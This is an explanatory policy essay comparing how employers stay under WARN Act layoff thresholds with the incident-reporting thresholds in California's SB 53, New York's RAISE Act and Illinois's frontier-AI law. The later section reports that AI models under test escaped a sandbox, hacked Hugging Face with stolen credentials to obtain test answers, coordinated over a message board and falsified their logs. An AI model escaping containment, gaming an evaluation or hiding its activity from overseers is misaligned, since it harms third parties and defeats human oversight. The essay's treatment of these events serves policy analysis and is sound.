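The WARN headcount is also complicated, and the employer does the counting. An employer that decides it has only 95 full-time employees sends no notice, so it can undercount without declaring a false number. Its workers may not know how many of their colleagues were too new or worked too few hours to count. They can challenge the count in court, but only after they have lost their jobs.

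### When linked companies count as one employer

Companies can also fall below the limit if the law counts each part of a corporate group separately. A parent company with 70 employees and its subsidiary with 60 would each fall below a limit of 100, even though they have 130 together. The WARN Act defines an employer as a business enterprise but does not explain how to treat a parent and its subsidiary, so courts have had to decide.

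The Department of Labor's regulations list five factors for courts to consider:

- whether the companies have the same owners
- whether they share directors or officers
- whether one company controls the other in practice
- whether their personnel policies come from the same source
- whether their operations depend on each other

Courts have also used an older test from federal common law to decide whether two companies are really one integrated business. Its four factors are ownership, management, control of labor relations and how closely the operations fit together. Other courts have used state law, which generally focuses on how far a company controls its own business decisions. GAO found that most courts combined these tests, which meant similar companies could get different results. Officials told GAO that the department had never meant its five factors to replace the existing test.

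In *Childress v. Darby Lumber* (2001), a federal court in Montana treated a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single business. Together they had more than 100 employees, so the Act applied. Courts can use the same tests to decide which company has to pay when a subsidiary closes without notice and has no money left.

Sales and bankruptcies can also make it unclear who must give notice. A New York court held in 1998 that a company that had sold its business did not owe notice to workers the buyer later laid off. A federal appeals court decided that a bankrupt company that was only winding up its affairs was no longer an employer under the Act. GAO suggested in 2003 that Congress define "employer" for closely related companies.

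### The limits in the state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical thresholds. California's SB 53, as published by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the original training and any later fine-tuning or other major changes. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

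California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue. CalMatters wrote that the law only targets companies with $500 million in annual revenue, which is true of many of its duties but not this one. The section on civil penalties names only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), makes the same distinction.

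This leaves smaller developers with a duty to report but little reason to fear ignoring it. California's whistleblower protections also apply at these developers, so the state might still learn of incidents they don't report. Under the WARN Act, by contrast, the same threshold determines which employers must give notice and which must pay if they don't.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold, which narrowed the group of developers covered.

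Revenue is easier to check than computing power, but it's a poor measure of a young AI company's resources. A laboratory that raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a frontier model would not count as large if it had almost nothing to sell. The limit also applies to the previous year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

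The table applies the California and New York rules to four invented companies.

| Company | Must it report incidents? | Does the law set a fine for not reporting? |
|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary with no revenue that trains a frontier model for a group earning $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| An independent developer that trains a frontier model and earns $50 million | Yes | No |
| An independent developer whose equally capable model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations | No | No |
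| A hospital that uses another company's frontier model | No | No |

### Subsidiaries and affiliates

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies might arrange their operations to stay below the revenue limit. The state laws make that harder than the WARN Act does because they count the revenue of affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same controlling owner. Moving a model into a subsidiary with no revenue would therefore not help a company stay below the limit.

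Disputes about control will still arise, because the definition of an affiliate gives no ownership percentage. Suppose a cloud computing company owns 30 percent of an AI startup, supplies all its computing power and appoints some of its directors. If that amounts to control, the startup counts as large from the day it begins training a frontier model, but otherwise it may remain small for years. Courts have answered this kind of question inconsistently under the WARN Act.

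The laws add affiliates together for revenue but not for computing power. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and its sister company continues the training with another 2 × 10²⁵, the finished model is over the limit. But California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use, and neither company has used enough, so arguably neither would have to report. New York and the Illinois General Assembly handle this better because they define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. SB 53 has no such definition, so a California court might need to treat the two companies as a single business, as the Montana court did with the lumber companies.

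A sale could leave a similar gap. A company that buys a frontier model may not count as a frontier developer because it did not train the model, and the seller may no longer have access to it. New York requires large developers to file a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, which would at least alert the state to the sale.

These disclosure statements also make it easier to tell which companies are covered. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. New York will also publish the names of the large developers that have filed, while the WARN Act has no equivalent list of covered employers. But smaller frontier developers don't have to file, so New York may not know they exist.

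### Small developers with capable models

California's legislature recognized that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, could one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might then be needed. For now, a company whose models all stay below 10²⁶ training operations has no duty to report an incident, however capable the models are. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents with their less powerful models, but they don't encourage reporting by companies that have never trained a frontier model.

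The comparison with layoffs is weakest here. An employer's size limits how many people it can lay off, but the computation used to train a model sets no such limit on the harm the model can do. If a developer finds a way to use less computation to train a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack, the attack could be just as damaging as one aided by a larger training run. The WARN Act could exempt 98 percent of employers and still cover most workers, because they worked for the other 2 percent. The AI thresholds will work as well only if dangerous capabilities stay concentrated among the developers that use the most computing power.

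According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a state-commissioned report that heavily influenced SB 53 argued that fixed thresholds can miss risky smaller models and catch harmless larger ones. The report favored considering several factors together. That might track risk better, but it would also give companies and courts more to argue about, as the WARN Act's tests for linked companies have done.

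Critics also fear that developers will keep their models just under 10²⁶ operations. A company competing to build the best model would sacrifice a lot by doing this, since it would give up computing power that could improve the model. The French evidence suggests that undercounting operations would be an easier way to stay under the threshold. For example, the definition does not mention computing used to generate training data with another model, so developers might disagree about whether to include it. Outsiders would find it hard to check the total because the developer has the training records.

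By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider how simple they are to apply, whether a company can tell in advance that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. The French study is a strong reason to give weight to verification, even if the resulting definition tracks risk a little less closely.

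### Companies that use another developer's model

Most businesses that use frontier models have not trained one. A hospital that builds a scheduling assistant on another company's model is not a frontier developer, so it has no duty to report. Fine-tuning the model would probably not change that in California or New York, because the hospital itself would use only a tiny amount of computing power. The Illinois definition is shorter and less clear on this point.

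If the hospital's assistant caused a critical safety incident, the company that trained the model would have to report it, but only once that company knew about it. The hospital might be the first to notice, and the incident reporting sections do not require it to tell the developer. The hospital could use the channel for reports from the public if its staff knew the channel existed and realized the event qualified.

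The problem is worse for models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, because the original developer may have no record of who is using the model or what went wrong. A legislature could close part of this gap by requiring businesses that use frontier models to tell the developer about serious incidents. It might make more sense for businesses that use downloaded models to report directly to the state, since the developer would know little more than they do.

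## Which layoffs count, and how employers stay below the threshold

Employers large enough to be covered by the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act owe notice only for certain job losses. A plant closing requires notice if at least 50 workers at a single site lose their jobs within 30 days. A layoff without a closing requires notice only if it meets that same minimum and also affects at least 33 percent of the site's workforce, but the percentage requirement doesn't apply to layoffs of 500 or more workers.

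These tests leave out most mass layoffs, and employers can adjust several of the numbers involved to stay below the thresholds. Lawyers have long said that some employers do this, but there appears to be no published estimate of how many.

### Counting the job losses

The Act counts a job loss if the employer dismisses a worker, lays them off for more than six months, or cuts their hours by more than half in every month of a six-month period. It does not count people who resign, retire or are dismissed for cause. If 56 people were due to be dismissed and seven agreed to resign, only 49 job losses would count.

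Employers leave part-time and recently hired workers out of these figures, as they do when working out whether the Act covers their company. Suppose a factory with 160 employees lays off 55 of them, or 34 percent. If all 55 work full-time and have been there for years, the factory must give notice. If ten of them started four months ago, only 45 count and the factory doesn't have to notify anyone. But the Congressional Research Service points out that when a layoff does meet the threshold, the employer must notify the workers it didn't count too.

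Temporary workers hired for a particular project, by contrast, count toward the threshold but have no right to notice. The Department of Labor's regulations, in eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), give the example of a project that employs 10 permanent and 40 temporary workers. Closing the project counts as a plant closing, but only the 10 permanent workers are entitled to notice.

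An employer counts the site's workforce on the day the first notice would be due. If the count is unusually high or low that day, the employer can use a more typical figure, such as a recent average, but not to evade the Act.

The difference between a closing and a layoff can matter more than any of these details. A plant closing can be the shutdown of just one "operating unit" within a plant, such as a distinct product line or work function. An employer with 600 workers at a plant owes notice if it shuts the 60-person paint shop, but not if it cuts 60 jobs across all the plant's departments, because that is a layoff of only 10 percent of the workforce.

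### What the one-third rule leaves out

The one-third rule means that the number of layoffs an employer can make without notice depends on the size of the site.

| Full-time workers at the site | Smallest layoff that requires notice | Share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 300 | 99 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 330 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 495 | 33% |
| 3,000 | 500 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

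According to GAO, the rule exempted 45 percent of mass layoffs in 2001. About 415,000 people lost their jobs in these layoffs, an average of about 130 per layoff. The layoffs that did appear to require notice affected about 300,000 people. Dropping the rule might not have extended notice to all 415,000, because GAO listed each layoff under only one reason for exemption, and some of these layoffs may also have been exempt as seasonal.

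A percentage test spares large sites from giving notice every time they make a modest cut. But a worker who is one of 130 people laid off needs time to find another job, whether or not most colleagues stay. Philo (2008), in *Statement of John C. Philo*, made this argument to a Senate committee on behalf of the Sugar Law Center and asked Congress to drop the percentage test. One of the center's examples was Raydon, a Florida company that makes simulation training products. In August 2007 it cut 95 jobs, about 32 percent of the site's workforce, and gave the employees a few hours to clear their desks. Had it cut a few more jobs, it would have owed notice to everyone it laid off.

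### Adding up separate layoffs

The aggregation rule is meant to stop an employer from avoiding the Act by dismissing 49 people every month or so. If two or more groups at one site lose their jobs within 90 days, and each group is too small to require notice, the employer must add them together. The only exception is when the employer shows that the job losses had "separate and distinct" causes and were not an attempt to evade the Act.

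The law firm Poyner Spruill advises employers to count layoffs together if they share a purpose, such as responding to the same downturn or the loss of the same major contract. A factory that lays off 30 people and then 30 more two months later could probably show that the causes were separate if the first layoff followed the loss of a customer and the second followed a warehouse fire, but not if both were part of the same cost-cutting plan.

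GAO gives two examples of how the rule applies to a company with 150 employees that makes three layoffs within 90 days.

| Sizes of the three layoffs | Total | Who is entitled to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 and 20 | 60 | All 60 workers |
| 20, 20 and 60 | 100 | Only the 60 workers in the last layoff |

In the second example, the last layoff is large enough to require notice on its own. The rule combines only groups that are each below the threshold, so it adds the two layoffs of 20 together but leaves out the last one, for a total of only 40. The company has cut two-thirds of its jobs, but 40 of the laid-off workers have no right to notice. They would have had that right if the last layoff had been smaller than 50. The example assumes the layoffs are more than 30 days apart. If the last two fell within 30 days of each other, the company would have to count them as one layoff of 80.

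To apply these rules, an employer has to count the job losses in the 30 days and the 90 days before and after each layoff, including planned ones. GAO found 68 reported court decisions about the Act between 1998 and 2002, and the threshold was the most common issue. Lawyers who had worked on such cases said neither the statute nor the department's guidance explained the calculation well enough.

### Why a sharp threshold invites gaming

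An employer that lays off workers without notice could save hundreds of thousands of dollars by staying just below the threshold. Suppose a site has 150 full-time workers, each paid $200 a day, and the employer wants to cut 56 jobs immediately. That is 37 percent of the workforce, so the employer must give 60 days' notice. If it gives none, it may owe each laid-off worker pay for those 60 days. Most appeals courts that have ruled on the question count only workdays, which makes 42 days' pay. The total for 56 workers is 56 × 42 × $200, or $470,400.

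The employer could instead dismiss 49 people now and keep the other seven until the 90-day window has passed. Those 49 have no right to notice because they number fewer than 50 and make up just under 33 percent of the workforce. There are about 64 workdays in 90 days, so keeping the seven costs 7 × 64 × $200, or $89,600. Splitting the layoff saves the employer $380,800.

This assumes that the workers produce nothing of value in the extra time, that the site has no other layoffs, and that the employer would certainly have to pay if it broke the law. It also ignores benefits and legal fees. On these assumptions, obeying the law by keeping all 56 workers through the notice period would also cost $470,400, so even a law-abiding employer has a reason to split the layoff. If the workers did some useful work, both options would become cheaper, but splitting would still cost less.

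The least realistic assumption is that the employer would have to pay. If it expects less than a 19 percent chance of paying the $470,400, it would save more on average by ignoring the Act than by splitting the layoff. An employer therefore has little reason to split a layoff unless it takes enforcement seriously. Stronger enforcement without a better threshold could lead to more gaming.

The incentive is so large because the cost jumps at the fiftieth worker. Dismissing 49 people without notice costs nothing under the Act, but dismissing 50 costs $420,000 because the employer then owes notice to all of them. Each further worker adds only $8,400. The employer can avoid the $420,000 by keeping one person for another 64 workdays, at a cost of $12,800.

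A duty that rises gradually would remove this jump. Suppose a law entitled each worker to half a workday's notice for every person laid off, up to 42 workdays. Each worker would be entitled to 28 workdays' notice in a layoff of 56 people and 24.5 in a layoff of 49.

| The employer's choice | Cost under the current rule | Cost under the gradual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss all 56 now | $470,400 | $313,600 |
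| Dismiss 49 now and keep seven for 64 workdays | $89,600 | $329,700 |

Under the gradual rule, splitting this layoff would cost the employer $16,100 more than dismissing everyone together. Employers planning larger layoffs would still have some incentive to keep some workers. One that planned to cut 84 jobs could save $40,000 by keeping 20 of the workers, compared with $257,600 by keeping 35 under the current rule.

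The gradual rule also has drawbacks. The 56 workers would get less notice than the Act now gives them, and an employer that laid off ten people would owe each of them a week's notice. A legislature could choose a different slope, but a steeper one would bring back some of the incentive to split layoffs.

British law takes a step in this direction. Employers there must consult workers' representatives before large layoffs, which the law calls collective redundancies. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Threshold for triggering collective redundancy obligations* (2026), employers must start consulting at least 30 days ahead for 20 to 99 job losses at one establishment and at least 45 days ahead for 100 or more. An employer planning just over 100 job cuts can therefore gain only 15 days by dropping below 100, although dropping below 20 still removes the duty altogether.

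### How much gaming there is

The evidence that employers deliberately stay below the WARN Act's thresholds is mainly testimony. Lawyers told GAO that some employers manipulate their numbers to qualify under the one-third rule, or lay people off in waves so that they never reach the threshold within 90 days. Lawyers for both workers and employers said some employers were so skilled at this that workers found it hard to know whether their rights had been violated. Their agreement makes the account more believable, because employers' lawyers have much less reason than workers' lawyers to exaggerate the problem. But GAO did not estimate how many employers did this.

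Parker Poe's *WARN Act Does Not Prohibit Employers From Spacing Layoffs*, a law firm's note to employers, also states that some stagger their layoffs to avoid giving notice. It adds the more innocent reason that an employer may not know how many jobs it will eventually cut, and that a second layoff within the window could make it liable to people it has already dismissed. The note says employers can avoid such claims by delaying later layoffs until the window has passed.

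A case against Vanderbilt University prompted the note. The workers accused the university of manipulating the timing of its layoffs. Vanderbilt dismissed 194 people on July 1, 2013. On September 17, 78 days later, it told another 279 that their jobs would end on November 16, 138 days after the first layoff. It sent them home on full pay until then. Each group was below the applicable threshold of 500 workers, but both sides agreed that the total would have reached 500 if the second group had lost their jobs in September.

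The trial court ruled for the workers because the second group had handed in their badges and laptops in September and could not come back. The appeals court reversed that decision in *Morton v. The Vanderbilt University* (McKeague, 2016), holding that people still have a job while they receive pay and benefits, even if they do no work. The opinion also found "nothing illegal about an employer spacing out layoffs" beyond the 90-day window. The court did not have to decide whether Vanderbilt had chosen the dates to stay outside that window, because on its reading the motive made no difference.

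The ruling makes the window fairly easy to avoid. If an employer announces a second layoff more than 30 days after the first and gives the second group 60 days' notice, the two sets of job losses will be more than 90 days apart, and the employer can escape its duty to give the first group notice.

None of these cases shows how common gaming is. Raydon's 32 percent looks suspicious, but some layoffs will fall just below any limit by chance. Economists would look for bunching just under the threshold. They usually fit a smooth curve to the cases further away, use it to predict how many should fall near the threshold, and compare this with the actual number, as *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) explains. There appears to be no such estimate for the WARN Act.

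One reason may be that the data leave out layoffs just below the threshold. The federal layoff statistics required at least 50 unemployment claims, so they would miss a layoff of 49, and employers that stay below the threshold have no duty to file a notice. A researcher could instead look for avoidance around the one-third rule, since those statistics recorded the size of many workforces. If employers often adjust the size of layoffs to avoid giving notice, there should be unusually many layoffs of 31 or 32 percent of the workforce and unusually few of 33 or 34 percent.

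### Measured evidence from other thresholds

Employers in France have moved layoff dates around a different kind of threshold. Khoury (2021), in *Unemployment Benefits and the Timing of Redundancies*, studied a benefit for people who lose permanent jobs because their employer is in economic difficulty. From late 2011, those who had been in the job for at least a year could receive 80 percent of their previous gross pay, while those with less than a year received between 57.4 and 75 percent. Khoury examined records of 636,350 layoffs over three years and found that the number of layoffs jumped by 36 percent at the one-year mark.

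Employers might have other reasons to end jobs after exactly a year, so Khoury also looked at the two years before the change, when a similar benefit required two years in the job. The jump at one year was then only 16 percent, and there was a jump of 32 percent at two years, which disappeared once the threshold moved. Among people who lost permanent jobs for other reasons and could not get the benefit, there was no significant jump at one year.

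Khoury estimates that employers delayed about 10 percent of the layoffs that would otherwise have fallen in the eight weeks before the one-year mark, and 17.4 percent of those in the last four weeks. Employers were probably responding to the benefit, because the jump in layoffs moved when the threshold did.

The French employers had less to gain from a delay than an American employer near the WARN threshold, because the unemployment insurance system paid the benefit. Khoury suggests that they agreed to delays mainly to avoid disputes and protect their reputations. But their workers also wanted the delay, whereas workers lose out when an employer avoids giving WARN notice. The French delays lasted no more than about eight weeks, while an employer that splits a layoff to avoid WARN has to keep some workers for three months. The study shows that employers can and do change layoff dates because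 of a legal threshold, but its 10 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often they do so to avoid WARN.

Public purchasing is a closer match in one respect, because the officials who must follow the rules also estimate the value of each contract. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examined Colombian contracts just below two legal limits. Among small purchases valued within 5 percent of the limit, an estimated 86 percent of contracts were beyond the number that a smooth distribution of values would predict. At the higher limit for tenders, the figure was 63 percent. Some officials may have entered the limit itself as a round figure, which the law allows for small purchases. Excluding contracts valued at exactly the limit, the shares are still 82 and 59 percent.

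It is much easier for an official to change an estimate than for an employer to split a layoff, because the employer has to pay people to stay. The French firms that declare 49 employees whatever their real size also suggest that people prefer the easiest way to stay under a limit. For a layoff, the easiest way might be to persuade a few people to resign, or to decide that two buildings are separate sites.

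Some employers almost certainly keep layoffs below the WARN threshold on purpose, since doing so is legal, lawyers describe how, and it can save a lot of money. But this probably explains only a small part of the layoffs that the Act doesn't cover. An employer that cuts 130 jobs at a site with 1,000 workers is 200 short of the threshold and doesn't need to change its plans to avoid giving notice. Most of the 415,000 workers exempted in 2001 were probably exempt because of where Congress set the limits.

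### Dispersed sites and remote workers

The single-site rule also excludes large layoffs when the employer isn't trying to avoid it. According to Philo, the mortgage lender Mortgage IT cut about 580 jobs in October 2007 across the United States, where it had about 40 locations. The following January, the Sugar Law Center heard from workers at closed offices in Ohio and Texas, each of which had lost 28 to 38 jobs. None of those closings reached the threshold of 50 jobs, so the workers had no right to notice.

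An employer has some control over what counts as a single site, because the definition in the eCFR regulations depends partly on how it organizes its staff. Buildings across the street from each other may form one site, and so may warehouses further apart if the employer regularly moves the same staff between them. But two assembly plants on opposite sides of town are separate sites if they have different workers, and so are neighboring buildings with separate managers, products and workforces.

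Law and the Workplace's *Congress Proposes Major Overhaul of WARN* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't state whether remote workers belong to a single site. The regulations assign people who work away from the employer's premises to their home base, or to the site that gives them work or receives their reports. The rule's examples are railroad workers, bus drivers and salespeople because the department wrote it in 1989. A court could apply the rule to a programmer who works from home, or it could decide that the home is a site with one worker.

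Counting remote workers as part of an office does not always help them. Suppose a headquarters has 200 office workers and 400 remote workers, and the company lays off 70 of the office workers and 50 of the remote workers. If only office workers count, the company has laid off 35 percent of the site's workers and owes notice to those 70. If remote workers count too, it has laid off 120 of 600 workers, or 20 percent, and owes no notice. This happens because, under the one-third rule, each worker added to the site's headcount raises the number of layoffs needed to trigger notice.

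A bill in Congress, the Fair Warning Act, would change most of these rules. It would require notice when an employer lays off 10 or more people at one site within 90 days, or 250 or more regardless of where they work. It would also count remote workers and drop the percentage test. A cut of 580 jobs like Mortgage IT's would require notice under the 250-worker rule, no matter how many offices it was spread across.

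Britain is already moving to a similar system. Its current trigger of 20 job losses at one establishment lets employers with many small sites dismiss large numbers of people without consulting them. A 2025 law added a second trigger for the whole organization, and in March 2026 the Department for Business and Trade proposed setting it at a fixed number between 250 and 1,000. Parliament must approve the number before it takes effect, according to the department's *Make Work Pay* consultation page.

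The department considered a percentage threshold but provisionally rejected it. With a 10 percent threshold, an employer with 50,000 workers could dismiss 4,999 without consulting anyone. Employers with high turnover could also miscalculate their workforce, and unions might dispute the result. As an alternative to a single number, the department proposed a tiered trigger of 250, 500 or 750 job losses, depending on the employer's size. This would create new jumps between tiers, so an employer with 2,499 workers would have to consult over 250 job losses, while one with 2,500 could cut 499 jobs without consulting.

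The new trigger would catch few extra events. The department estimates that a threshold of 250 would lead to 97 more consultations a year, and a threshold of 1,000 would lead to 19. It has little evidence on how often dispersed layoffs escape the current rule. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's assessments of new regulations, asked the department for evidence of the cases it had mentioned and of the scale of the problem.

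### Rules for numerical triggers

A law that requires companies to report events above a certain size, whether measured in lost jobs, injuries or dollars of damage, should have a trigger with few conditions. To check whether a layoff required notice, a worker may need to know which colleagues were part-time or new, where the site ends, and how many people worked there on a particular day. A fixed number of job losses is much easier to check. Its main drawback is that very large employers will reach it often, but a legislature can choose a higher number to reduce this.

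The period over which separate events add up should be long. Philo asked Congress to extend the WARN window from 90 to 180 days. In the earlier example, keeping seven workers for 180 days would cost about $180,600, still far less than $470,400. But an employer at that site could save money by splitting only layoffs of 50 to 72 workers, instead of 50 to 98 under the 90-day window. A longer window therefore works best with a duty that rises gradually.

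A long window will also join unrelated layoffs, and an employer cannot give notice in January of a layoff that it first considers in May. The law needs to let companies show that their layoffs were separate, but the burden of proof should fall on the company, because it knows why it chose the dates and has the documents to prove it. The WARN Act already puts that burden on employers, but only for layoffs within 90 days of each other, so an employer that waits until day 91 doesn't have to explain anything.

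Spanish law extends the protection beyond a single 90-day window. According to the law firm Conesa Legal, if a company makes a series of dismissals over successive 90-day periods to stay below the threshold, and has no new grounds for them, the later dismissals are void. Proving that intent is difficult, but under such a rule employers can't be certain of avoiding the law by waiting long enough. If a similar rule had applied to Vanderbilt, the court would have had to ask why the university chose those dates.

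## Which AI incidents count

Layoff laws can set a threshold by counting lost jobs. AI incidents have no common unit, so legislators have listed kinds of events and, for most of them, added a minimum amount of harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report, but whether they were right depends on a few words in the law's definition of an incident.

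### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, as published by AGORA, lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Event | What else must be true | Must harm occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury results | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | This causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
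| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | It happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Stealing them counts as a critical safety incident only once someone is hurt. The developer may never find out about an injury, because the thieves would run the model on their own computers.

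The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
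- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks from information that is easy to find elsewhere, from lawful federal activity, and from harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

It is unclear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has materialized. The more natural reading is that the harm itself must pass the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, though a lawyer could argue that any harm is enough once such a risk starts to come true. The table applies the first reading to five invented events.

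| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and nobody is known to be hurt | No |
| A frontier model escapes its developer's control and breaks one person's arm | Yes |
| A frontier model gives expert help with a chemical attack that kills 30 people | Probably not |
| A frontier model acting alone does $900 million of damage in a cyberattack, and nobody is hurt | Probably not |
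| A frontier model falsifies logs to hide from its developer during ordinary work, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes |

SB 53 also put a slightly wider definition of an incident into the state's whistleblower law. Under that definition, which appears in Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107*, stealing model weights also counts if it damages property. The reporting duty has no such wording, and it's hard to see why the two should differ.

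### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, lists the same four kinds of event. It adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, which makes the $1 billion threshold harder to reach. New York also requires a report when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, while California, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), requires one only when an incident has definitely occurred.

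Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's core requirements as substantially the same as the other two states', with the same exclusions from catastrophic risk. Any gap in California's definition therefore probably exists in all three states' laws.

The EU AI Act sets a much lower bar. Under its Article 3(49), a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

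- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident counts if it seriously injures even one person, and the model does not have to be out of control. But *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that all four categories require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights.

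The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models covers four groups of risks: weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Its section on reporting also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. A company that has signed the code may therefore have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

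According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, a closed computing environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software libraries. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access.

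According to OpenAI, the models then attacked Hugging Face because it might have the test answers. They used stolen credentials, among other methods, and took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation.

Later findings made the episode look worse. About 1,200 AI agents had found a message board and used it to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs.

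At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The harm requirements in the definition of catastrophic risk exclude this incident, because nobody was reported hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The definition does cover what the models did, which was to carry out a cyberattack without human direction and evade OpenAI's control.

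The remaining category, deception of the developer, requires no harm. SB 53 excludes evaluations only in this category, and only if they are "designed to elicit this behavior." That exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking. The exclusion should not cover agents that falsified their logs if "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, but it might if the phrase means getting past security controls of any kind.

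The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. It could reasonably argue that it did, since hundreds of agents hid some of their activity while attacking a real company. Snow testified before METR published its report in late August, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. The case against a duty to report was strong given the facts public when he testified, but it is weaker now.

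One of the models was unreleased, but this did not matter because SB 53 covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from releasing it. The reporting form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

### Wiener's earlier bill and OpenAI's amendments

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the hack that he still thought the law was strong, though he didn't consider the work finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

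The text of that bill mostly supports him. In AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an incident is reportable if it "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. The harm itself does not have to happen. The increase in risk must come from one of four sources:

- a model acting autonomously when no user asked it to
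- the theft or escape of model weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or enable critical harm

When models break out of a sandbox and attack a company nobody told them to attack, the incident counts as both autonomous behavior and a failure of controls. OpenAI could still have argued that the hack revealed a danger without increasing it. By counting increases in risk, SB 1047 would have covered more events than a rule limited to deaths and injuries, but it would also have led to more disputes, because an increase in risk is much harder to establish.

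OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, but on August 21, 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it would define as conduct that *could* get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

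The word "could" means danger alone would be enough, and the Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify. Other escapes might not. For example, Mission Local mentions a case in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, which may not have involved confidential information. A model that sabotaged its own developer's systems would not qualify, because no other organization would be involved.

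A duty to monitor would also not, by itself, require a developer to report what it found to the state. To require that, the legislature would have to add this conduct to the definition of a critical safety incident.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a critic, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He thinks the proposals could protect OpenAI from competition because newer developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI had made a similar point to Newsom a year earlier, when it was arguing for fewer state rules. Kimura's objection to continuous monitoring is fair, since OpenAI says that monitoring takes substantial engineering work and computing power. The objection is much weaker for reporting, because a company that already knows its model broke into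 someone else's system can describe what happened in a page.

### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues studied whether rules for escalating AI incidents would catch the events they are meant to catch. They developed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, and applied them in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Is this kind of incident within the scope of the rules?
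3. Is it so dangerous that officials should act before anyone confirms harm, such as help with a weapon, stolen weights or loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
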